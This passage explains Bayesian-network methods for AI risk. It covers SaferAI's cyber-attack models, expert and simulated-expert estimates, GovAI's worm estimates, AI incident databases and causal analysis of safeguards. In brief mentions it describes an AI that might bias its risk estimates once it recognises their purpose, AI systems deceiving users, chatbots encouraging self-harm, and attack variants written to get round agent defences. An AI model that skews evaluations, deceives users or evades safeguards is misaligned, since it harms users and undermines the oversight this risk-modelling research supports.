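The team measured AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five from each. In the network, a benchmark's state is the hardest selected task the AI can complete, and each factor that AI might change has one of the benchmarks as a parent.

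The probability of success is itself a product of several steps, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A scenario includes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. If sᵢ means success at step i, and B is the score on the benchmark assigned to that step, then

P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Some steps have several possible methods, which the team combined with AND and OR gates. It also used a "CHOICE" gate for cases where any method would do but the attacker can try only one. If two independent methods work 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time, while one who has to choose succeeds at most 30%.

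### How much of this is a network

The paper acknowledges that the network is "somewhat underparameterized" and "cannot be used for arbitrary inference". For example, it can't give the probability that attackers succeeded at one step given that they succeeded at some other step. The tables give the probability that a step succeeds if the previous one did, but not if the previous one failed. The team didn't need those missing entries to calculate the probability that a whole attack succeeds.

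Once an analyst enters the benchmark scores, only multiplication remains. This gives the same result as calculating a fault tree once for each score, which is how fault-tree analysts can handle a known common cause. As with time pressure on offshore platforms, a shared parent improves on this only if its state is uncertain, and SaferAI fixed the scores in its main results. If an analyst entered uncertain scores, the two benchmarks would vary independently because neither node has a parent, even though an AI that is good at one is probably good at the other.

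The formula also conditions each step only on the one before. The result is exact if an attacker who fails at one step can never succeed at a later one, but the paper says its steps need not follow the order of the attack. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, and each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time against them and 20% of the time against the rest. All three steps succeed in 26% of attempts, but the formula gives 23%. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

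A more important omission is the link between the four main factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the models don't include this. In the table above, suppose that the 8% and the 120 attackers are averages of two equally likely cases. In one, attacks succeed 4% of the time and attract 60 attackers, and in the other they succeed 12% of the time and attract 180. The expected loss then rises from $264 million to $330 million.

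SaferAI's networks are therefore close to a tree with one shared parent. Analysts could add more dependencies in the software, but the published estimates benefit little from that option.

### Nine experts with fifty estimates each

SaferAI asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company by an organised criminal group. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached, nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them.

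The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. Between the rounds, superforecasters led a discussion of the main disagreements. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

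The team then fitted a probability distribution to each answer. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, which can only take values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If a is 10, m is 20 and b is 150, the mean is 40, twice the most likely value. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore underestimate risk whenever their uncertainty is mostly on the high side.

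To combine the answers, a program repeatedly chose one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves some experts' tendency to give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert expects AI to leave all four factors unchanged, which leaves the risk unchanged, and another expects each factor to triple, which increases the risk 81-fold. The average is a 41-fold increase. If the program had chosen an expert separately for each factor, the average would have been only 16-fold.

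The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the benchmark task was harder. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

A few high estimates had a large effect on the total. The average increase in risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the samples. This can easily happen with nine people. If eight expect AI to double the risk and the ninth expects a hundredfold increase, the average is almost 13-fold.

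### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked whether the answers were plausible.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, so these differences multiply. If the simulated experts put each of the three at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth as large. The human experts' actual estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher.

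Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but it is of limited use if the quantities account for most of the disagreement about the total. The five simulated specialists are not independent, since the same language model produced them all, and their estimates varied less than the human experts' did. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could do a harder task, even though they were told it could do all the easier ones too.

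In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. A more capable AI might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight and checking them against real data where possible.

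SaferAI ran one check on a human reviewer. It altered three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test would take little effort to repeat with more human reviewers and with simulated ones.

### What the nine models found

AI as capable as the best available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs, where, according to the simulated experts, AI already helped people research targets and write personalised messages. Expected losses generally rose further with an AI that could complete the hardest selected tasks in both benchmarks.

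The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the paper also identifies a cause in the estimates themselves. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Suppose the estimate without AI is the PERT distribution above, with a mean of 40. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps slightly might raise the most likely value from 20 to 22 but give a range of 15 to 35. The mean would fall to 23, so the model would show AI reducing the risk by more than 40%. Such ranges could also have made the increases in the other seven scenarios too small.

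To find out which factors drove the increases, the team used Shapley values. This method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. The team applied it to the logarithm of the loss, which turns the multiplication into addition, so the order makes no difference and a factor's contribution is just the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented example at the start of this section, the shares are:

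- probability of success: 48%
- attempts per attacker: 23%
- number of attackers: 19%
- damage per success: 10%

In SaferAI's results, no single factor was the main driver across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts was not the main driver in any of them. The simulated experts expected attackers who tried more often to run short of infrastructure or attract police attention. Shapley values are a convenient summary of the estimators' beliefs, but not independent evidence for them. They also show only each factor's share of the change, so 50% of a small increase looks the same as 50% of a large one.

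The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions, but suggests that they can help with setting priorities. However, the ranking of scenarios could be wrong as well as the totals if simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities. Scenarios in which AI mainly brings in more attackers would then look less serious than those in which it mainly makes attacks more successful.

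The results are also out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and the October 2025 results assume an AI that solves 55%. The corresponding figure for BountyBench is 12.5%. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a dramatic improvement in developing software exploits in 2026. Because the estimates are linked to benchmarks, an analyst can enter a higher score without consulting the experts again. The results for an AI that completes the hardest selected tasks are probably a better guide now. But those tasks are the top of the scale, so further improvement in AI would not change the estimated loss until someone added a harder benchmark and repeated the study.

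### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues' January paper proposes a different use for networks. Many AI developers have published thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards, but these often rely on terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. Jackson and colleagues also object that developers treat the thresholds as yes-or-no limits and don't attach probabilities. A few thresholds are numerical. The AI company Magic uses a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

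Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold down into variables and connect them in a network. Their sample threshold is crossed when an AI model changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats defenders face. One node, the increase in phishing due to AI, has four possible states. Their probabilities might depend on which AI tools are available and how well existing filters detect phishing. The final node could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", whose probabilities would change as new evidence came in.

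Some of that evidence exists. In one experiment cited by Jackson and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages that an automated AI system had researched and written. Messages written by human experts had about the same click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. But Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and haven't published a fully quantified one. They note that no standard way exists to turn evaluation results into probabilities, a problem SaferAI tried to solve with its experts.

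A network doesn't by itself make a vague threshold precise. A 30% probability of a "dramatic" shift means little until someone defines "dramatic". Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide which risks are intolerable, that statistical methods can't settle this, and that rules are needed for what a developer must do at each probability.

Dollar losses are easier to define, but a threshold could apply to the average loss or to the chance of a very large one. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1% annual chance of losing $10 billion have the same average, though a regulator might accept only the first. SaferAI's models can't distinguish between these cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* presents its approach as a way to estimate the probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount, but its simulation covers only uncertainty about the average,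 not variation from year to year. It can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that average annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but not one about the chance of a $10 billion year.

### An estimate for computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used a much simpler model for rare, large attacks by data-damaging worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers and lock or destroy their data. They estimate that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion.

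They argue that one capability holds most attackers back, which is the ability to develop what they call "elite exploits". These take control of widely used software without anyone having to click on anything. Both of the 2017 worms used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Because there is a single main obstacle, a short model may be enough. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the expected damage from a first major attack is

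probability that they are able × probability that they are willing × damage

Halstead and Righetti then considered what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed anyone could download the AI and it had no safeguards. They made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each wave. The model implied that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

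Survey respondents also estimated overall risk directly, without using the model. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI had this capability. Their median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These totals aren't directly comparable with the model's figures, which cover only the first attack, but both methods suggest billions of dollars in added damage.

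The experts and superforecasters gave similar totals but disagreed, both within and between the groups, about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone had read an earlier version of the report and may have been influenced by it. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are probably too late, and say it is hard to rule out that a freely available version of Mythos without safeguards would already qualify.

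### Asking for the total directly

GovAI's survey suggests that SaferAI may not have needed 50 estimates per expert. It could have described an AI system to the experts and asked how much damage the system would cause in a year. One question takes much less time to answer than 50, so more people could answer it. Experts could also allow for effects that the models leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals or heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences.

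*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges two drawbacks of splitting a broad question about an attack into narrow ones about its steps. Experts who answer the broad question draw on knowledge that no list of steps would capture. With narrow questions, each expert may also imagine a different kind of attack, so the combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

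SaferAI's main reply is that a detailed model shows where people disagree, which can be useful even when their overall estimates match. Suppose one expert thinks a group of attackers is 20% likely to be able to launch a worm and 60% likely to be willing, and another thinks the reverse. Both put the chance of an attack at 12%, but the first has more reason to worry about an AI that makes attackers more capable. A survey that collected only overall estimates would miss this difference.

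However, a model can be used to find only disagreements about the quantities it includes. Two experts might agree on all ten factors in the ransomware scenario and still expect very different losses, because one thinks early successes would attract many more criminals. They disagree about the model's structure, which SaferAI chose, and the results would not show this because both experts' estimates would produce the same total.

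There is some evidence that breaking a question into parts improves estimates, and some that simple models do as well as complex ones when data are sparse. Neither finding shows whether 50 estimates are better than one for AI-enabled attacks, so it is best to ask for both, as Halstead and Righetti did. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two, but it could by adding one question about the total before its experts see the individual steps. If their direct answers were consistently several times higher or lower than the model's, SaferAI would have reason to look for a missing factor or dependence before collecting more estimates for the factors already in the model.

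## Whether accident and incident databases can supply the network

Most of the probabilities in the cyber models came from human or simulated experts. An analyst can instead learn a network from records of past failures, as safety researchers have done for ships and chemical plants. The resulting networks show which conditions tend to occur together in accidents, but not how likely an accident is, because the records leave out the times when nothing went wrong. The public databases of AI incidents have this weakness and others, and nobody appears to have learned a network from them.

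### Learning the probabilities

If the analyst already has the arrows and the records are complete, filling in the tables is mostly counting. If filter F missed 11 of 20 recorded requests that used technique T, the entry is 55%. But an outcome that never occurred gets a probability of zero, as probably happened in the oil-tank network. The usual remedy is a prior in the form of imaginary cases. Suppose a variable has k states, and one of them occurred n times in N records. Adding one imaginary case to each state gives

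(n + 1) / (N + k)

Fan, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporation of human factors into maritime accident analysis*, learned a network from the records of 208 vessels in nine types of accident. They give flooding a probability of 3.69%, which matches a count of seven vessels if one is added to the count for each accident type, (7 + 1) / (208 + 9). Without that addition, the probability would be 7 / 208, or 3.37%.

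Adding one imaginary case per state makes little difference there, but it can dominate a larger table. The network's variable for ship type has ten states. If its parents were accident type (nine states) and what the ship was doing (eight states), its table would have 72 rows, with fewer than three real vessels per row on average. The ten imaginary vessels added to each row would usually outnumber the real ones and pull the probability of every ship type towards 10%.

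When some entries are missing, analysts often use expectation maximisation. Suppose a report states that both filters missed a request but not whether the request used T. The earlier tables give T a probability of 93%, so the algorithm counts the report as 0.93 of a case with T and 0.07 of a case without. It does the same for every incomplete report, recalculates the tables using these fractional counts, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, lists handling missing entries among the main advantages of networks. But the basic method assumes that an entry's value doesn't affect whether it is missing. If investigators mention T only when they find it, a blank usually means that T was absent, and the algorithm will overestimate how common T is.

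### Learning the arrows

One way to learn the graph is to test which variables are independent. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either overall or given the values of some others. With enough test results for the two filters, it would find that their misses are related overall but unrelated among requests with T and among requests without it, so it would remove the line between F and G and keep the lines from each to T.

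The other main approach gives each candidate graph a score, which rises with its fit to the data and falls with the number of probabilities it needs. Hill climbing adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time for as long as this improves the score. It can stop at a graph that no single change would improve, even if a very different graph would score higher. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) used this method on road crashes, and the researchers then slightly adjusted the graph using their own knowledge of crashes.

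Neither approach can always determine which way an arrow points. These three graphs all imply that F and G are independent given T, and nothing else:

- F ← T → G
- F → T → G
- F ← T ← G

Any data that fit one of these graphs fit the other two equally well, however many records there are. The exception is a graph such as F → harm ← G, in which two unrelated causes share an effect. The causes are independent overall but become dependent once we know whether the harm occurred, and an algorithm can detect this pattern. In other cases, the analyst needs an experiment, the order of events or other outside knowledge to decide which way the arrows point. If unrecorded factors affect both ends of an arrow, it may not predict the effect of a safeguard even when its direction is correct.

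### A network from 893 chemical accidents

Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven Bayesian network of management and organizational factors*, used 893 accidents from 1980 to 2022 in eMARS, the European Commission's database of major industrial accidents. For each accident, they recorded which of 23 equipment, human and organisational factors had failed. Their algorithm used independence tests to find which factors to link and a score to choose which way each arrow pointed. They ran it on 2,500 random resamples of the records and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of the resulting networks.

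The surviving network links five organisational factors to operator error and deliberate rule-breaking. The researchers themselves set the direction of one arrow, from procedures to training, because a company writes its procedures first. The table for operator error shows what the network learned:

| Probability of operator error, given an accident | Procedures adequate | Procedures inadequate |
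|---|---|---|
| Training adequate | 10.9% | 36.2% |
| Training inadequate | 44.5% | 60.2% |

Noisy-OR, the shortcut experts use to fill in large tables, predicts 60.3% for the last entry from the other three, which is almost exactly the value in the table.

The network is much less impressive as a predictor. In cross-validation, which tests a model on records left out of its training, it was wrong about operator error 17.4% of the time. The network attributes 19% of accidents to human error, about nine-tenths of which is operator error, so always predicting "no operator error" would be wrong about as often.

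Yang and colleagues recognised that 19% was far too high for ordinary operation, because every record was of an accident. They tried to correct for this with a standard human-error rate of 0.1%, of which 0.09% was operator error. But their corrected figures give operator error a probability of 1.3% with adequate procedures and 7.8% without, and no weighted average of those two figures can be 0.09%. The researchers say the absolute level matters little because they wanted to compare the factors, and they found training and procedures to be the most important. But lowering the overall error rate doesn't correct the relationships between factors, which still come from accidents alone.

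### Networks from maritime investigations

Fan and colleagues' network draws on 161 British and Canadian investigation reports from 2012 to 2017 and has 25 factors, including the ship's age and its safety culture. They used a tree-augmented network, which fixes much of the structure in advance. Accident type is a parent of every factor, and the algorithm chooses only a second parent, from among the other factors, for every factor except one.

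Experts reviewed the arrows and changed none, but this gives the network only limited support because many of the arrows run from the accident to its possible causes. An expert can agree that accident type and ship age are related without believing that the type of accident affects the ship's age. Ship age was the most informative factor, but knowing it reduces uncertainty about the accident type by only 1.8%.

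Fan and colleagues also tested the network on a 2019 collision that was not in the data, and it gave collision a probability of 78.1%. The result is encouraging, but it is only one case. The probability is also conditional on the ship having had an accident, because the network has no state for a safe voyage.

The choice of network structure can change the result considerably. *Dynamic evolution of maritime accidents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared a tree-augmented network with one that arranged the factors in layers. Based on ship-related factors, the layered network gave a 74.7% probability that an accident would be "very serious", and the tree-augmented network gave 99.4%. The tree-augmented network predicted severity better, but an analyst who had tried only the layered one would not have known how much the result depended on the structure.

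More records would make the tables more reliable. *A data driven Bayesian network model for risk influencing factors* used 55,469 maritime accidents from 2002 to 2022, which is enough to fill many rows, but the data include no voyages without accidents.

### Why unrelated causes look opposed

Suppose two independent faults, A and B, each affect 10% of AI deployments, and either one always causes an incident. Nothing else does. In 1,000 deployments, we would expect:

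| | Deployments | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 90 | 90 |
| B only | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 810 | 0 |

An incident database would contain 190 records. Fault B appears in 100 of them (53%), but in only 10 of the 100 incidents with fault A (10%) and in all 90 incidents without A. The two faults look strongly negatively correlated, although they are unrelated.

This is selection bias. If only A and B cause incidents, every incident without A must involve B. A structure-learning algorithm would therefore link A and B, and a manager who believed the link might worry that fixing A would cause B. The effect weakens if incidents have other causes, but it does not disappear. If 5% of the deployments with neither fault also had incidents, B would appear in 69% of the incidents without A, still far more than 10%.

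Incident-only data can also hide a common cause. An incident database for the two-filter system would contain only requests that both filters missed. Since neither filter succeeds in these records, no algorithm could estimate from them how often one misses when the other does. If anyone recorded the use of T, the analyst might see that 93% of the requests used it, but could not tell that it more than triples the risk.

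The records also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. In the network by Fan and colleagues, about 24% of the vessels are more than 20 years old. If such ships also make 24% of voyages, their accident rate per voyage is the same as that of other ships. If they make 12%, their rate is about 2.3 times as high. The accident reports don't show which is true, but port records might.

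### What the AI incident databases record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) compares two of the best-known public databases. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group them into incidents. The database covers alleged harms and near harms that involve AI, and contained 1,460 incidents at the time of the comparison. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident).

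The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by type of risk, cause and severity. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 the tracker covered 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. The tracker makes the AIID easier to analyse but doesn't add an independent set of incidents.

These totals are larger than the number of accidents in the chemical network, but the records contain less of the information needed to build a network. Many show that something happened without describing the AI system's capabilities or the tools it used, a problem participants raised at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe. It is often unclear how much the AI contributed, and portals that track software vulnerabilities usually don't record AI's role. To learn a network like the one for the filters, an analyst would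 need to know which safeguards were running and which failed in every incident.

The way researchers classify incidents can remove even more information. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigned one primary failure mode to each. This is reasonable for counting, but a network learned from those labels could never show two failures occurring in the same incident. According to the study, one product can also generate many incidents, so the records are not independent. A hundred complaints about one chatbot may reveal little more about causes than ten.

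#### Which incidents get in

For an incident to enter one of these databases, somebody must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and make it public. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these six stages multiply. If half the incidents reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would be recorded. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people are the most likely to be recorded, while slow or widely spread harms usually aren't.

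Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, but that individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. A network that treated the number of reports as the number of incidents could mistake either effect for a change in risk.

Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading the counts can be. They studied conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in a filtered part of the OECD monitor. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries, they were left with only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

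They then estimated the denominator, mainly from figures that OpenAI had published about its users:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose while use did not fall. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

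Developers have better data on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have poor incentives to share their findings. A draft of the EU's code of practice would require a root-cause analysis of serious incidents, which could supply the missing causes. But Mengesha and colleagues report that the authorities who receive incident reports under the EU's AI Act have no mandate to combine or publish them. The eMARS database of chemical accidents is a possible model, since it withholds the names and locations of sites to encourage companies and authorities to report honestly.

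### Near misses

Near-miss records can supply some of the information missing from incident-only data, because they include cases where a safeguard worked. In the two-filter example, F misses 1,000 of every 10,000 harmful requests. G then catches 675 of these, and the other 325 cause harm. A database of harms contains only those 325. If the developer also records the 675 near misses, it can calculate that G misses 32.5% of the requests that get past F.

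The records have to be fairly complete. If staff reported only half of the near misses, the estimate would rise to 49%. Compulsory reporting may help. *Usability of Accident and Incident Reports for Evidence-Based Risk Modeling*, a ship-grounding study by Mazaheri, Montewka and colleagues (2015), covered 115 accident reports and 163 near-miss reports. It found mandatory incident reports useful for understanding which safeguards work, but considered voluntary ones, in their current form, not very reliable for risk models.

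AI near misses are especially unlikely to reach a database built from news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that technical incidents without serious harm seldom become news, so such a database would miss many cases of an AI system deceiving its users. The AIID and the OECD monitor accept near harms or hazards, but someone has to report them. A developer could record near misses without relying on news coverage by logging every request that one filter misses and another catches.

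### Language models as coders and sources of priors

Reading hundreds of reports takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it for years. Tirunagari (2015), in *Data Mining of Causal Relations from Text*, tried to extract causes from maritime accident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and cites a 2024 demonstration by Mylius that used language models to suggest candidate causes for fault trees. *Exploring hazardous chemical explosion accidents with association rules and Bayesian networks* built a fault tree from patterns in the records of 129 Chinese accidents, then converted it into a Bayesian network.

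There is little evidence yet on how accurately language models code AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with a panel of people on two questions, and its answers fell within the range of human disagreement. They call this a sanity check because the sample was too small to show that the model was as good as the panel. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that its language-model coders may have misread some of them.

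Even a fairly accurate coder can produce poor data about rare causes. Suppose a cause is present in 10% of reports, and the coder marks it in 90% of those reports but also in 5% of the reports where it is absent. One-third of the coder's marks will be wrong. Errors that follow a pattern are worse for a network. If the coder marks training as poor whenever a report mentions an operator's mistake, the algorithm will find a strong link between the two that exists only in the coding.

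Language models can also propose a prior for the analyst to combine with the data. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) did this in *AutoElicit* for linear models, which predict by weighting each input and adding up the results. They used 100 differently worded prompts to ask a language model for its best guess at each weight and its uncertainty. They combined the answers into one prior distribution, then updated it with real data.

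The most convincing test used private medical records, which the language models could not have seen in training. The task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With the language model's prior, the system needed about 15 labelled examples to match the best accuracy it reached with an uninformative prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study. The benefit varied by task and model. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo gave a prior no more useful than an uninformative one, while two other models gave considerably better priors.

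Capstick and colleagues did not test the method on a network's probability tables. To adapt it, an analyst would have to decide how many observed cases the language model's estimate should count as. Suppose the model estimates that a filter misses 10% of requests, and tests find 9 misses in 30. If each of the model's 100 answers counts as one case, the combined estimate is 14.6%. If all 100 together count as five cases, it is 27.1%. The smaller weight is easier to defend because, as with SaferAI's simulated experts, all the answers come from one model. In the medical study, a bad prior would have led to visibly poor predictions. But when a row of the table has no incidents behind it, the estimate comes entirely from the prior, and the database cannot be used to check it.

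## Whether a network can show what a safeguard does

Before paying for a safeguard, a developer needs to know how many incidents it would prevent. A Bayesian network learned from records gives the incident rate among deployments that already use the safeguard, which can be a poor guide to the safeguard's effect. If a company puts its strictest safeguards on the deployments where it expects the most trouble, those deployments may have more incidents than the rest even though the safeguards work.

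### An effective safeguard that looks harmful

Suppose a company runs 10,000 deployments of an AI system, and a fifth of them are high-threat, meaning that capable attackers are interested in them. The company uses strict monitoring in 90% of the high-threat deployments and 10% of the rest. Monitoring halves the incident rate in both groups, from 20% to 10% in the high-threat deployments and from 2% to 1% in the rest.

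| | Deployments | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-threat, monitored | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| High-threat, unmonitored | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Other, monitored | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Other, unmonitored | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All monitored | 2,600 | 188 | 7.2% |
| All unmonitored | 7,400 | 184 | 2.5% |

Monitored deployments have almost three times the incident rate of unmonitored ones because 69% of monitored deployments are high-threat, compared with 3% of unmonitored ones. Threat level is a confounder because it affects both whether the safeguard is used and whether an incident occurs.

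The observed rates are still useful for prediction. An insurer who knows only that a deployment has monitoring should put its risk at 7.2%. This is conditioning. The company, however, wants to know what would happen if it monitored every deployment or none, which is a question about intervening. The shares of high-threat and other deployments would stay at 20% and 80%, so the incident rates would be

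all monitored: 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 2.8%

none monitored: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 5.6%

A manager who trusted the observed rates would switch monitoring off, and the company's overall incident rate would rise from 3.7% to 5.6%.

### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, represents an intervention as a change to the graph. The network for this example has arrows from threat level to monitoring, from threat level to incidents, and from monitoring to incidents. To set monitoring from outside, the analyst deletes every arrow into it, fixes its state and leaves the other tables alone. The notation for this is do(x), and it removes one factor from the usual product:

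- before: P(threat) × P(monitoring | threat) × P(incident | monitoring, threat)
- after do(monitoring): P(threat) × P(incident | monitoring, threat)

Adding up over the threat levels gives the back-door adjustment formula, in which x is the safeguard, y the outcome and z the confounder:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Conditioning uses the same incident rates with different weights:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

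High-threat deployments have a weight of 20% in the first formula and, when x is monitoring, 69% in the second. Every quantity in the adjustment formula comes from ordinary records, so a company that has recorded threat levels can estimate the effect of monitoring without an experiment.

Pearl's back-door criterion concerns "back-door" paths, which connect the safeguard to the outcome through an arrow into the safeguard. The adjustment variables must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of the safeguard. Suppose monitoring works by leading staff to suspend suspicious accounts. An analyst who adjusted for suspensions, by comparing only deployments with equal numbers of them, would hide much of the benefit, even though the extra adjustment might seem more careful.

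### Assumptions that the records cannot test

Every causal conclusion rests on some assumption that observational data cannot test, according to Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009). More data gradually outweighs a poor prior probability, but it does not correct a wrong causal assumption.

The direction of the arrows is one such assumption. Somebody might draw the arrow from monitoring to threat level, arguing that strict monitoring attracts attackers who take it as a sign of something valuable. The new network fits the records exactly as well as the old one. But monitoring now has no incoming arrows to cut, so intervening gives the same result as conditioning, 7.2% with monitoring and 2.5% without. The same records therefore support opposite advice, depending on which way the arrow points. The company could settle this dispute by checking whether its threat assessments came before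 its decisions to monitor.

MTAIR's arrows need not be causal, so they could not show what a safeguard does. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that comparing safeguards calls for a model of the causal pathways, while deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold may call for a different model.

The network must also include every important common cause of the safeguard and the outcome. If the company had never recorded threat levels, its data on monitoring and incidents would look the same as data from a company whose monitoring caused incidents. Measuring a common cause poorly can be almost as bad as leaving it out. If the company labels each deployment as high-threat or not, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, adjusting for the label gives an incident rate of 4.6% with monitoring and 3.0% without, so monitoring still looks harmful. If 2% of the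 labels are wrong, monitoring looks helpful but seems to prevent about a quarter of incidents instead of half.

Pearl's 1995 paper offers a second method, front-door adjustment, for some cases where nobody has measured the confounder. It would work here if monitoring prevented incidents only through account suspensions, and if threat level affected suspensions only through monitoring. The second condition is unlikely to hold, because more attackers would mean more accounts to suspend. Pearl also gives three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that if an effect cannot be recovered with these rules, no other method can recover it from that graph and passive records. The analyst then needs stronger assumptions or an experiment.

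### When attackers change method

An intervention in Pearl's sense leaves every other mechanism as it was, but attackers may respond to a new safeguard. So far, attackers who met monitoring at one deployment could look for another without it. If the company monitors everything, they have more reason to learn how to make their activity look ordinary. Suppose this raises the incident rate in monitored high-threat deployments from 10% to 16%. The overall rate becomes

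0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 4.0%

The network predicted that extending monitoring would lower the rate from 3.7% to 2.8%, but the rate has risen. Monitoring everything is still better than monitoring nothing, but extending monitoring would make matters worse whenever adaptation pushed the high-threat rate above 14.6%.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides some evidence on how much adaptation can matter. Wang, Alam and colleagues simulated reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm, ran five current models in the simulations, and added defences. For some defences, they then wrote a variant of the scenario designed to get round the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models.

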